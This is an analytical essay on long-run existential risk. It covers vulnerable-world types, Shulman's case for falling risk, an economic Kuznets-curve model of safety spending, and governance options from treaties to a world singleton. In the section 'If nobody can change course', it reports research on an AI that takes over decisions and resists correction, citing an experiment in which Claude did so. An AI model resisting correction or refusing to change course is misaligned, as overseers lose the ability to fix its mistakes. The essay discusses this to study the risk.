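A Type-0 vulnerability is a risk that a technology will devastate civilization by accident. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the Earth. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but their analysis could have a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. Bostrom reserves this category for cases in which even a well-coordinated world would have gone ahead. The Manhattan Project would have been closer to Type-2a if its leaders had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting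 the atmosphere, because they might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would build one first.

The exhaustion argument works best against Type-0 vulnerabilities, because a hidden flaw in nature can destroy a civilisation only if someone triggers it, and a civilisation that had tried everything would have nothing left to trigger. The other three types can last as long as the relevant technology does. Bostrom says that a vulnerability opens when people make the dangerous discovery and closes when they can affordably prevent unacceptable damage or lose the ability to cause it. If no protection is possible and nobody forgets how to do the damage, the world is permanently vulnerable. He allows that destruction might have the advantage over protection even at technological maturity, and he looks for a general remedy in policing and global governance.

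### Shulman's seven reasons

Shulman gives no date by which inventions will run out, and he does not need one. His seven reasons for expecting the risk to fall almost to zero, from a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post, are these:

1. Wealth and technology will protect people from every natural disaster.
2. Cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilisation will protect them from biological threats.
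3. Advanced technology will protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a nuclear war.
4. Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so that industry can regrow after a disruption.
5. Settlements in space will ensure that a local disaster remains local.
6. Aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, and many other threats.
7. Advanced technology will make lasting policies possible, such as AI enforcement of a treaty against wars of mass destruction, and the world will probably settle into some stable condition.

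These are reasons to think that people will be able to resist, survive or prevent dangers, so they address the state risk that the exhaustion argument leaves out. Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a robust condition. Leaving aside possibilities such as divine intervention or the shutdown of a simulation we live in, he puts the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, roughly how often he would expect humanity to encounter alien civilisations. At that rate, humanity would have a half-life of about 69 million years.

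Shulman has worked out the biological case most fully. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), he argues that people could immediately contain any new natural pandemic or biological attack if they extended existing technologies. Sequencing the genetic material in a sample of air or sewage can reveal an unfamiliar germ before doctors have a test for it. Filters and protective suits keep germs out whatever their genes, and heat or ultraviolet light kills them. Robots can keep essential services running while people stay apart.

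Such measures can end an outbreak even if they are imperfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others, and air filters, masks and sterilisation each block half of the remaining transmission. The number of people each person infects falls from 5 to 2.5, then 1.25, then about 0.6. Once it is below one, the outbreak dies out. People can also put the whole system in place in advance, whereas they can't make a vaccine until they know what it is for. Shulman expects the costs to keep falling, so he thinks biological risk need not limit how long civilisation lasts.

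*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) describes two attacks such a system would have to withstand. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, someone releases a lethal and very contagious respiratory germ in several travel hubs, and essential services break down because people are justifiably afraid to go to work. Good protective equipment might keep those services running. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a germ spreads widely before people realise it is dangerous, so detection would have to work continuously, even during long periods with nothing to find. A system that protected hospitals and power stations in rich countries might save civilisation, but it would leave billions of people exposed.

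Shulman's measures also work best against germs that pass from person to person. They would do less against something that spread through soil or the sea, because nobody can filter a whole ecosystem.

Local production would help people recover from a disaster rather than prevent it. A modern factory depends on many suppliers for parts and materials, and it may have to close if one of them fails. If a product needs 100 suppliers and each has a 99 per cent chance of surviving a disaster, the chance that all of them survive is only 37 per cent. With five suppliers, it is 95 per cent. Shulman expects industry to become more like information goods, which people can copy cheaply from any surviving original. A town with the right designs, energy, raw materials and a few versatile machines could then make more machines and gradually rebuild the rest. Thousands of such towns, like Eubanks's hard drives,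 would be very hard to destroy, provided they did not all fail together.

But a town that could make almost anything could also make weapons. Governments control nuclear weapons partly by controlling a few scarce materials and large, conspicuous factories. To keep a similar bottleneck in biotechnology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people would not own DNA synthesis machines themselves. Cheap local production would remove such bottlenecks. It would make it easier to recover from a collapse, but also easier to mount attacks. Shulman, who gives the subject one line, does not say which effect would be larger.

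### Power within reach of small groups

*The discount rate is not zero* opposes Shulman's conclusion on three grounds: present threats will linger, people will keep creating new ones, and the barriers to using them will keep falling. On these assumptions, it estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. However, the estimate uses a constant rate of catastrophe, and much of the dispute is about whether that rate will fall. One reader improved on the first point by observing that lingering threats grow with the number of actors. Precautions that are adequate for ten high-security biological laboratories may be inadequate for a hundred, and a cold war among twenty countries would involve 190 pairs of rivals, compared with one pair in a cold war between two countries.

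Nielsen (2024) gives a deeper reason to expect the barriers to fall. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, he argues that the better people understand the world, the more power ordinary individuals and small groups have to change it, for good and ill. He asks whether people will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap and easy procedure that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. He knows of none today, but thinks that under existing institutions people will probably discover one eventually, and that a superintelligent AI would greatly hasten the discovery.

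Nielsen's main evidence is that new knowledge has revealed dangers that would once have seemed absurd. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Without a good deal of modern physics, nobody would have expected them to destroy a city. We are protected from such weapons because their materials are hard to make. Energy is not the main obstacle, since Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to an explosion of 1,000 tons of TNT would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale prices. Nobody knows whether the materials for every comparable weapon will be hard to make.

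Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin protective layer. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a fire that spread across the planet, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example is a good illustration of his point that ignorance may be all that protects a civilisation, and that its members may be unable to tell.

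Nature has not stumbled on such a recipe in the Earth's billions of years, but this seems to be weak evidence that a deliberate attacker could not find one. Nielsen argues that natural processes are random and have covered only a minute fraction of the possibilities, whereas a scientist who understands a system can look directly for its weak points.

Nielsen's conclusion is still largely an intuition. He says he cannot give a detailed argument for it without conveying the whole culture of a field, and he suspects that physicists and economists disagree about it because their training gave them different expectations. Defence also need not fall behind as destructive power grows, since the same understanding produces both. Nielsen offers a rough converse to Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make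 their extinction nearly inevitable, even if they do not reform their institutions.

### Attack and defence at maturity

The safety of a mature civilisation therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage once both have the best technology available. Defenders will usually have far more people and resources, but attackers can choose the time and the method, and some of them need to succeed only once.

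A rough calculation suggests that the defence might have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them made one attempt per century with a weapon that could end civilisation, the defence could fail no more than once in 800,000 attempts to keep the total risk below 1 per cent per century. Meeting Shulman's figure of one in a million per century would allow only one failure in eight billion attempts. Ordinary policing is far less reliable than this, so a safe world would have to make nearly all such attempts impossible or ensure that no single success could end civilisation.

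The answer may also differ between technologies. Defences seem likely to work against most germs, if people build them, but Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protective technology against nuclear weapons. Nielsen worries about recipes that would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented. One example is a cheap method of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, though he considers it implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously, because something like them has already transformed the planet at least twice, at the origin of life and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. A single weapon this hard to defend against could keep the total hazard from falling, however good the defences were against everything else.

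The order of discovery matters too. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. But some technologies are both protective and dangerous. *The discount rate is not zero* puts the chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction this century at perhaps one in a million, and expects people to reduce it by learning to deflect asteroids. Sagan and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth could also push a harmless one onto it. Many more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so an attacker would have many to choose from.

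The natural risk from asteroids is so small that even a small risk of misuse could outweigh the benefit of deflecting them. A deflection system that eliminated the natural risk but created a one-in-100,000 chance per century of a deliberate impact would make the total risk ten times higher. But an asteroid is a poor weapon for almost any purpose. It might take years to arrive, astronomers could see it coming, other countries might push it away again, and one large enough to end civilisation would kill the attacker's own people. The danger is probably slight while only a few governments can move asteroids, and it would grow if the ability became cheap. Air filters don't pose this problem, because nobody can use them to start a pandemic. Shulman's case is therefore stronger for disease than for threats that people can stop only with machines as powerful as the threats themselves.

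## Will richer societies buy enough safety?

Most of Shulman's reasons for optimism concern what people will be able to do, but a society that could filter the air in every building may still decide that it costs too much. Some economists argue that richer societies will pay for safety because, as in Jones's model, people who grow richer value extra consumption less and staying alive more. If this effect is strong enough, existential risk will rise with technology for a while and then fall, even if every new technology is dangerous.

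Air pollution sometimes rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air. Economists call this upside-down U the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested a similar pattern for inequality. In a model that Nancy Stokey published in 1998, environmental damage grows exponentially with the economy and then falls sharply once people start to act. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to human survival in 2020. In "Securing Posterity", his essay for general readers in *Works in Progress*, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model in a December 2024 draft and call its central result the existential risk Kuznets curve.

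The analogy with pollution is imperfect. Smog comes back year after year, so people learn how it harms them. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so people would have to pay for protection against something they had never experienced.

### Consumption or safety

In the model, the level of technology, A, is the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g. An imaginary planner who governs the whole world chooses the fraction x that they actually consume, so consumption is C = Ax. The rest goes on safety. This includes spending, for example on detecting pandemics, and also the consumption people lose when the planner bans a dangerous product. The hazard rate is

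δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a positive constant, α measures how fast the hazard rises with technology if policy stays the same, and β measures how fast it falls as people give up consumption. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the fraction consumed cuts it to a quarter.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, which concedes that technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds. They assume that β is greater than 1, so that the first sacrifices reduce risk the most. They also assume that β is greater than α, and much depends on this. Replacing x with C/A gives

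δ = δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β

so a society that kept its consumption constant and spent every gain from new technology on safety would become steadily safer. If β were no greater than α, even this would not reduce the hazard, and people could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall to zero.

The planner values consumption much as Jones does, and γ again measures how fast extra consumption loses its value:

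u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

or the logarithm of C if γ is exactly 1. Life is barely worth living at C = 1. The planner discounts future utility at a rate ρ, which can be high, so she need not care much about the distant future.

At first she spends nothing on safety. People are poor, so sacrifices hurt, and v, the expected value of civilisation's future, is fairly low. She starts only when technology reaches the level at which

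δ̄ β v A^(α+γ−1) = 1

Until then the hazard grows at the rate αg. Afterwards she keeps two quantities equal:

C^(1−γ) = β δ v

The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage. The right side is the harm from the added risk of catastrophe. Raising consumption by 1 per cent raises the hazard by β per cent, and a catastrophe would destroy all the future's value.

The sudden start is unrealistic, since people already spend something on safety. Ord estimated that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger, because regulation also reduces consumption. In a variant of the model where the first sacrifices are extremely effective, the planner spends a little from early on, and the hazard rises and then falls smoothly. Its long-run behaviour is the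 same.

### Why the threshold is one

If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, at the rate

(β − α)(γ − 1)g / (β + γ − 1)

The total hazard is then finite, so humanity has a chance of lasting forever. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually, even though the planner makes the best choices by her own preferences.

This follows from the equation C^(1−γ) = βδv. When γ is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling, so v cannot exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). As people grow richer, the left side shrinks while v levels off, so the hazard must shrink too. If γ is 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

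When γ is 1, the left side is always 1. Consumption grows exponentially, so the value of the future, which rises with the logarithm of consumption, grows in proportion to time. The hazard therefore falls as 1/t, which is just too slow for the total hazard over all time to be finite. When γ is less than 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the left side, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

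In that last case, faster growth can even shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Suppose γ is 0.5, α is 1, β is 2, and technology's growth rate and the planner's discount rate are both 2 per cent a year. The hazard settles at 0.5 per cent a year, which gives civilisation a life expectancy of about 200 years. A society that stopped growing when its hazard was 0.1 per cent a year could expect to last 1,000 years.

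Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support a γ above 1, and they take 1.5 as a central estimate. But these studies concern how people save, invest and work at ordinary incomes. The long-run result depends on what people would want if they were thousands of times richer, which nobody has observed.

A γ above 1 is also not enough by itself. In more general versions of the model, safety can become so expensive that the planner stops consumption from growing. The left side of the equation then stops falling, and in the long run the hazard stops falling too.

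### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | Yearly growth of technology | 0.02 |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate | 0.02 |
| γ | How fast extra consumption loses value | 1.5 |
| α | How fast technology raises the hazard | 1 |
| β | How fast sacrifices lower the hazard | 2 |
| A₀ | Technology at the start | 2 |
| δ̄ | Constant in the hazard rate | 0.00012 |

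The simulation starts in 1949, when the superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war. In it, the risk of a catastrophe of humanity's own making is about 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks at a little under 0.2 per cent about 25 years from now, and then declines. From the present onwards, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

The date of the peak is not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the values of α, β and δ̄ to match the Stern Review's figure for the hazard today, to put the peak at about year 100 and to make the curve easy to see on a graph.

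The hazard also declines very slowly, eventually by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 173 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak. By the formula, humanity would not have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe from then on until about nine centuries after the peak. By that time technology would have grown about 65-million-fold, and people would be consuming less than one part in 50,000 of what they could, though they would still be over 1,000 times richer than at the peak. Such numbers are hard to take literally, and the 65 per cent seems to depend heavily on growth continuing at 2 per cent for many centuries.

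Safety could come sooner if each sacrifice reduced risk more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model a world in which each unit of consumption carries a small risk and safeguards fail independently, like Eubanks's hard drives. With the same growth and γ, the hazard eventually falls by 1 per cent a year, halving about every 69 years.

### Faster and slower growth

A permanent leap forward in technology lowers the total risk in this model, provided γ is above 1. If technology jumped by 22 per cent today, the equivalent of ten years' growth, humanity would skip ten years of hazard that would have added about 0.011 to the accumulated total. Its chance of survival would rise only from about 65 per cent to 65.7 per cent. A temporary boost before the peak would do harm, because people would face the dangers of more advanced technology for a while and then still have to go through the intervening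 years.

Faster expected growth also makes the future more valuable, so a planner who has begun to spend on safety spends more in the present. She also spends more if she cares more about the future. With the simulation's values, doubling the level of technology would eventually lower the hazard at any given date by about 13 per cent, whereas halving the discount rate would lower it by about 43 per cent. Greater wealth has a larger effect than greater patience only if γ is above 3, which is higher than the values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider realistic.

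Slower growth does not always make catastrophe certain. Suppose that technology grows as a power of time, A = t^k, so that its growth rate, k/t, gradually declines. Total hazard is finite only if

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

The 2024 draft has α − β in the denominator, which would make the bound negative, but the derivation requires β − α. With the simulation's values, the bound is 2.5/0.5 = 5, so technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time. If it grew at exactly the fifth power, the hazard would fall only as 1/t, so catastrophe would still be certain. Growth in that case would be 5 per cent a year in year 100, 1 per cent in year 500 and 0.5 per cent in year 1,000.

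### If the danger lies in discovery

If the danger comes from developing technologies, as in Jones's Russian roulette, the hazard also depends on how fast people develop them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add Ȧ, the speed at which technology advances:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

Suppose first that policy never changes. If ζ is 1, developing a set of technologies twice as fast doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. Faster development reduces the total if ζ is less than 1 and increases it if ζ is greater than 1, which could happen if hurried experiments overwhelm the people who check them.

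With a planner, the Kuznets curve still holds as long as β is greater than α + ζ. Faster progress also leads her to take more precautions. Once she has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk unless ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the simulation's values of β and γ. This result probably overstates the benefit of faster progress, because it assumes that each precaution covers every experiment under way, however many there are. Testing sewage for new germs does this, but protective equipment in one laboratory doesn't make other laboratories safer.

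Existing technology is dangerous too, so in the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimises the total risk from existing and new technology. They find that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Another passage from this version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that the safest rate may be finite, but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". The newsletter concludes that caution should mean guiding technology rather than slowing it. This does not follow, because the safest rate could be positive and still lower than today's.

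### Who would pay?

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the evidence for a time of perils is weak. According to *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in this model a larger economy raises annual risk, but growth can still be worthwhile because it makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. For example, an engineered pathogen is dangerous because people know how to make it, even if they consume little.

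Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their new model is robust to this criticism, and they are largely right. In the new model, technology raises the hazard directly, and consumption matters because people must give some of it up to be safe. The objection still leaves open whether β is greater than α, which would mean that people can always buy enough safety with the gains from new technology. Nielsen's recipe for ruin would be a technology for which those gains could not buy enough safety.

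Some evidence suggests that safety is cheap at present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Shulman and a co-author that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 per cent or less. This would remove at least a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of world consumption, which implies a β of about 87 instead of 2. But a planner would already have bought safety at that price, so the cheaper safety is, the less likely it is that anyone is making the planner's choices.

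This supports Thorstad's other objection, that safety is a global public good. A country that prevents a pandemic protects everyone but pays the whole cost itself, so each country has reason to do too little and rely on the rest. Richer countries would still do more than poorer ones. Suppose the simulated world consisted of ten equal countries, each counting only the benefits to its own people. By a rough calculation with the same equations, the hazard would keep rising for about a century and peak at around 0.9 per cent a year. It would then fall, eventually at the same rate as in the original simulation, but humanity's chance of survival would be about 10 per cent instead of 65 per cent.

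Rivalry is a more serious problem. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, "no matter how high consumption levels are". In the planner's equation, the benefit of taking risks shrinks as people grow richer. But if dangerous weapons also protect a country from its rivals, and this benefit does not shrink, the hazard need not fall to zero and catastrophe can be certain even if γ is above 1. Rivalry could therefore stop the Kuznets curve from coming down, whereas ordinary undersupply of safety only makes it higher. The objection still applies to the new model, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results assume good policy and that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could overturn them.

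### If nobody can change course

The curve also turns down only if whoever is in charge responds to the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what would happen if an AI that could do every economically valuable job better than people were in charge. They expect people to hand over more and more decisions to such an AI because human decision-making would be slow and costly, and they expect the handover to be irreversible. This could lead to disaster at once if the AI's goals conflicted with human flourishing, or later if the AI began with good goals but people could not correct it. For example, rapid growth might release a pollutant whose danger became apparent only after decades, and the AI might then refuse to change course.

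Growiec and Prettner write the probability of disaster as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over if it does, p₃ that its goals are then wrong from the start, and p₄ that it is not corrigible. If each is one-half, the total is about 19 per cent, and a third of this comes from the delayed route. They offer these numbers only as an illustration.

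The delay matters because the planner in the Kuznets model lets the hazard rise at first and relies on acting later. If an AI never acted, and the hazard in the simulation kept growing with technology, there would be an even chance of catastrophe within about 135 years. Growiec and Prettner expect a fully automated economy to grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. If technology grew by 25 per cent a year, there would be an even chance of catastrophe within about 21 years.

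The danger is that an AI could make a mistake permanent, either about what people want or about how large the risk is. Fixed values alone would not cause this. An AI with the right values and an accurate view of the hazard would change policy as circumstances changed, just as the planner does with her fixed values. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI to resist correction because new goals would interfere with its present ones, and they cite an experiment in which the language model Claude behaved this way. The experiment is evidence that such resistance can occur, but it provides little evidence about how likely a mistake is to be permanent.

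Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner might prefer not to build such an AI if she could not remove the risk of extinction. Getting rich quickly could outweigh that risk only if utility could grow without limit, which in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model requires a γ of 1 or less. So a γ high enough for rich societies to buy lasting safety also makes getting rich quickly a poor reason to risk extinction.

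## What changes in social organisation would be needed?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, one planner decides for the whole world. In reality, nearly 200 governments decide separately, often thinking about the next election or the nearest rival. Proposals for bringing real decisions closer to the planner's range from improving judgement while keeping every existing institution to creating a world authority that could watch everybody. The stronger proposals would deal with more dangers but also create a new one, because an authority strong enough to stop any threat to humanity could also prevent its own removal.

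### Growing wiser

Sagan wrote that if people kept accumulating power without wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". Ord hopes that humanity will mature. He treats it as a single agent, still in its infancy, that may acquire civilisational virtues such as prudence, patience, fairness and unity. A civilisation can have virtues that most of its members lack. For example, a country of impatient people may still act patiently if it once agreed to put its oil revenue into a fund that later governments cannot easily spend.

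Thorstad replies in *High risk, low reward* that this argument is "thin on details". Neither Sagan nor Ord explains what becoming wise would involve, why we should expect to become much wiser, or how wisdom would reduce the risk so quickly and by so much. Thorstad accepts that prejudice may recede and that people may get better at thinking about distant risks, but he considers these trends too modest to end a time of perils.

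Nielsen points out that violence between people has declined over the past four centuries even though science has given individuals far more power to do harm. A common explanation, which he takes seriously, is that cooperation, empathy and shared norms grew faster than the danger did. However, this decline reflects how most people behave, and a few exceptions may be enough to destroy a civilisation.

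Bostrom shows why improving people's motives might help little against such exceptions. Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill a great many others. Nobody knows how many willing users it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom treats each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, as about equally likely to contain the number. If the number could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, there are four such ranges, so halving the number of willing users, which covers less than a third of one range, reduces the risk by only 7 or 8 per cent. Better motives would help more where a few governments hold all the weapons. For example, a technology that rewarded whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the great powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

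In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann expected no general cure for the dangers of technology and thought safety would depend on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". A civilisation that relied on such decisions would never put the danger behind it unless its judgement kept improving or the decisions became rarer. If it faced one potentially fatal decision per century and got 99 in 100 right, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving 69 centuries.

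### How much could unity achieve?

If nations merged into a single actor, that actor would count the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody. But Thorstad says many nations already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so merging them could multiply the importance they give to existential risk by at most twenty. He thinks this is orders of magnitude less than a time of perils requires.

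His population figures are a little off. Only India and China have more than 5 per cent of the world's people. Each has about 17 per cent, so their factor is less than six. It is about 24 for the United States and well over 100 for Britain. Twenty is still a reasonable round number for the most powerful countries.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, with the values from their simulation, a twentyfold increase in importance would eventually cut the hazard about elevenfold. If the risk started at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, it would fall to about 1.6 per cent per century, and humanity would have less than a 4 per cent chance of lasting another 20,000 years. So if unity only made governments care more, Thorstad would be right that it could not bring security.

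But unity would also remove the fear of rivals that leads countries to build dangerous weapons. California and Texas do not aim missiles at each other, because neither fears an attack by the other. Thorstad's limit of twenty does not apply to this effect, which could remove most of the danger from rivalry between countries. Unity would not reduce the danger from a lone attacker or a laboratory accident.

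### A voice for future people

Institutions that represent people not yet born might make governments more patient. Thorstad mentions citizens' assemblies elected to speak for future generations and government commissioners whose job is to protect them. Such bodies could counteract the effects of short election cycles, and Thorstad accepts that similar reforms have already drawn more attention to climate change. These institutions suit slow dangers that people can see coming. Thorstad doubts that they would persuade anyone to make great sacrifices for the distant future, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves.

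Ord's estimate of one in six per century implies about a 12 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe within a seventy-year life, which gives voters reason enough to act for their own sake. Concern for future generations would matter more if the risk fell. At one in 10,000 per century, a person would face a lifetime risk of about one in 14,000 and have little selfish reason to pay for more safety, yet humanity would still probably not last a million years. Institutions for future people might therefore be most useful after the obvious danger had passed. They would also have to last, and Thorstad asks whether any institution founded today will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now.

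### Treaties and inspectors

Binding international control works by letting each country check that the others are keeping their promises, so it can safely keep its own. Such checks are easier for some weapons than for others, as Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nuclear plants are conspicuous, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect more than a thousand of them. Another agency verifies that countries destroy the chemical weapons they have declared.

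The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no such inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a sophisticated weapons programme long afterwards. Governments began work on a verification system in 1991, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001, arguing that the measures would not reveal cheating and would endanger its security and its companies' secrets.

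Inspectors would struggle in any case, because the same equipment makes medicines and weapons, and a cheat needs to hide very little. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, so one cell could in principle become a billion in ten hours. Nouri and Chyba compare the problem to cyber attacks, against which people rely on protective software and the police rather than trying to inspect every computer.

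Treaties have had some success. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) note that a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research, and they cite this against the common assumption that nobody can stop a militarily useful technology. Bayesian Investor (2008), reviewing Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that a fair number of countries have abandoned nuclear weapons programmes and that a few have given up the weapons themselves.

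These cases are encouraging, but the great powers gave up little they thought they needed. Bostrom points out that several decades of effort have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although both sides in the Cold War knew the danger was real. He also worries that countries may take decades to agree on a treaty, whereas a laboratory could publish a dangerous result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next.

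### Watching everyone and governing every state

Bostrom therefore argues that only two much larger changes would protect civilisation against dangerous inventions in general. Every state would need preventive policing reliable enough to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out an attack. The world would also need global governance that could settle the gravest disputes between states, even when they had strong reasons to cheat.

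Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation, that would mean imprisoning about 800,000 innocent people.

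The change needed depends on the danger. Weapons that anyone can make require preventive policing, because it can stop people whom no punishment would deter. Such policing is mostly unnecessary against something like extreme global warming, since emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards. That problem requires global governance, so that no country can leave the effort to others. Global governance would also remove the incentive for states to strike first, for example by ordering them all to give up their nuclear weapons and inspecting for compliance. A germ that could kill billions would require both policing and global governance, because an attacker could work in any country that refused to watch its citizens.

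Stronger policing without global governance might make war more likely. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. He thinks stronger policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, so that technological development could safely continue. The clearest exception is an unforeseen accident, since a united and well-policed world could still run an experiment without knowing it would be catastrophic.

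### One highest authority

A world with fully effective global governance would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Either a democratic world government or a dictatorship could be a singleton. Bostrom says that one superpower would in theory be enough for his purposes if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

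A simple example shows how a singleton would end an arms race. Suppose that each of two countries gains 2 units if it alone builds a new weapon, loses 5 if only its rival builds it, and loses 1 if both do. Each is better off building it, by 2 units if its rival holds back and by 4 if its rival builds. So both build it and lose 1 unit each, when they would have lost nothing if both had held back. Now suppose a singleton catches nine cheats in ten and imposes a penalty of 10 units on each one it catches. The average penalty for cheating is then 9 units, and the most a country can gain is 4, so neither builds the weapon.

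The singleton's inspectors don't need to catch every cheat, because governments usually want to survive and can be deterred. Deterrence fails if the weapon is powerful enough to overthrow the singleton, because a government that cheated successfully would never be punished. A singleton would therefore need overwhelming force, and Bostrom suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal for this purpose.

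Under a single world authority, factions could still fight a civil war, perhaps over that arsenal. The authority could also approve a dangerous technology by mistake. Because no independent country would remain to make a different choice, that mistake could endanger all of humanity.

A world government might also have the power to remove a danger and choose not to. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay that defends political liberty against Bostrom's argument, points out that many governments subsidise fossil fuels within their own borders, where no other state prevents them from stopping. Interest groups could capture a world government in the same way, and the essay argues that the problem would likely be worse because billions of people would share the cost.

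### A tyranny that nobody could end

The worst failure would be a permanent tyranny, a danger the economist Bryan Caplan considers in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). On the economics site Econlib (2008), he put the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He warned that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for something worse.

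Caplan's 5 per cent works out to about half a per cent per century, fifty times Ord's estimate for all natural risks together. The figure is a guess, as Caplan says. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years might still end, so the chance of one that nobody could ever overthrow should be lower.

Totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. But the main ones did not last very long, as Caplan noted on Econlib (2005), and that offers some comfort. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to return to fairly normal lives.

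In both countries, new leaders changed course. A world tyranny would have to find a way to prevent this, but unlike Stalin's and Mao's subjects, its subjects would have no freer or richer country to flee to or compare with their own. Bostrom similarly says that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way.

*Stable totalitarianism*, a forum overview, considers the danger less pressing than some others because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps. It would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. A world government would make the first step much easier, because a tyrant could control the whole world by capturing one institution.

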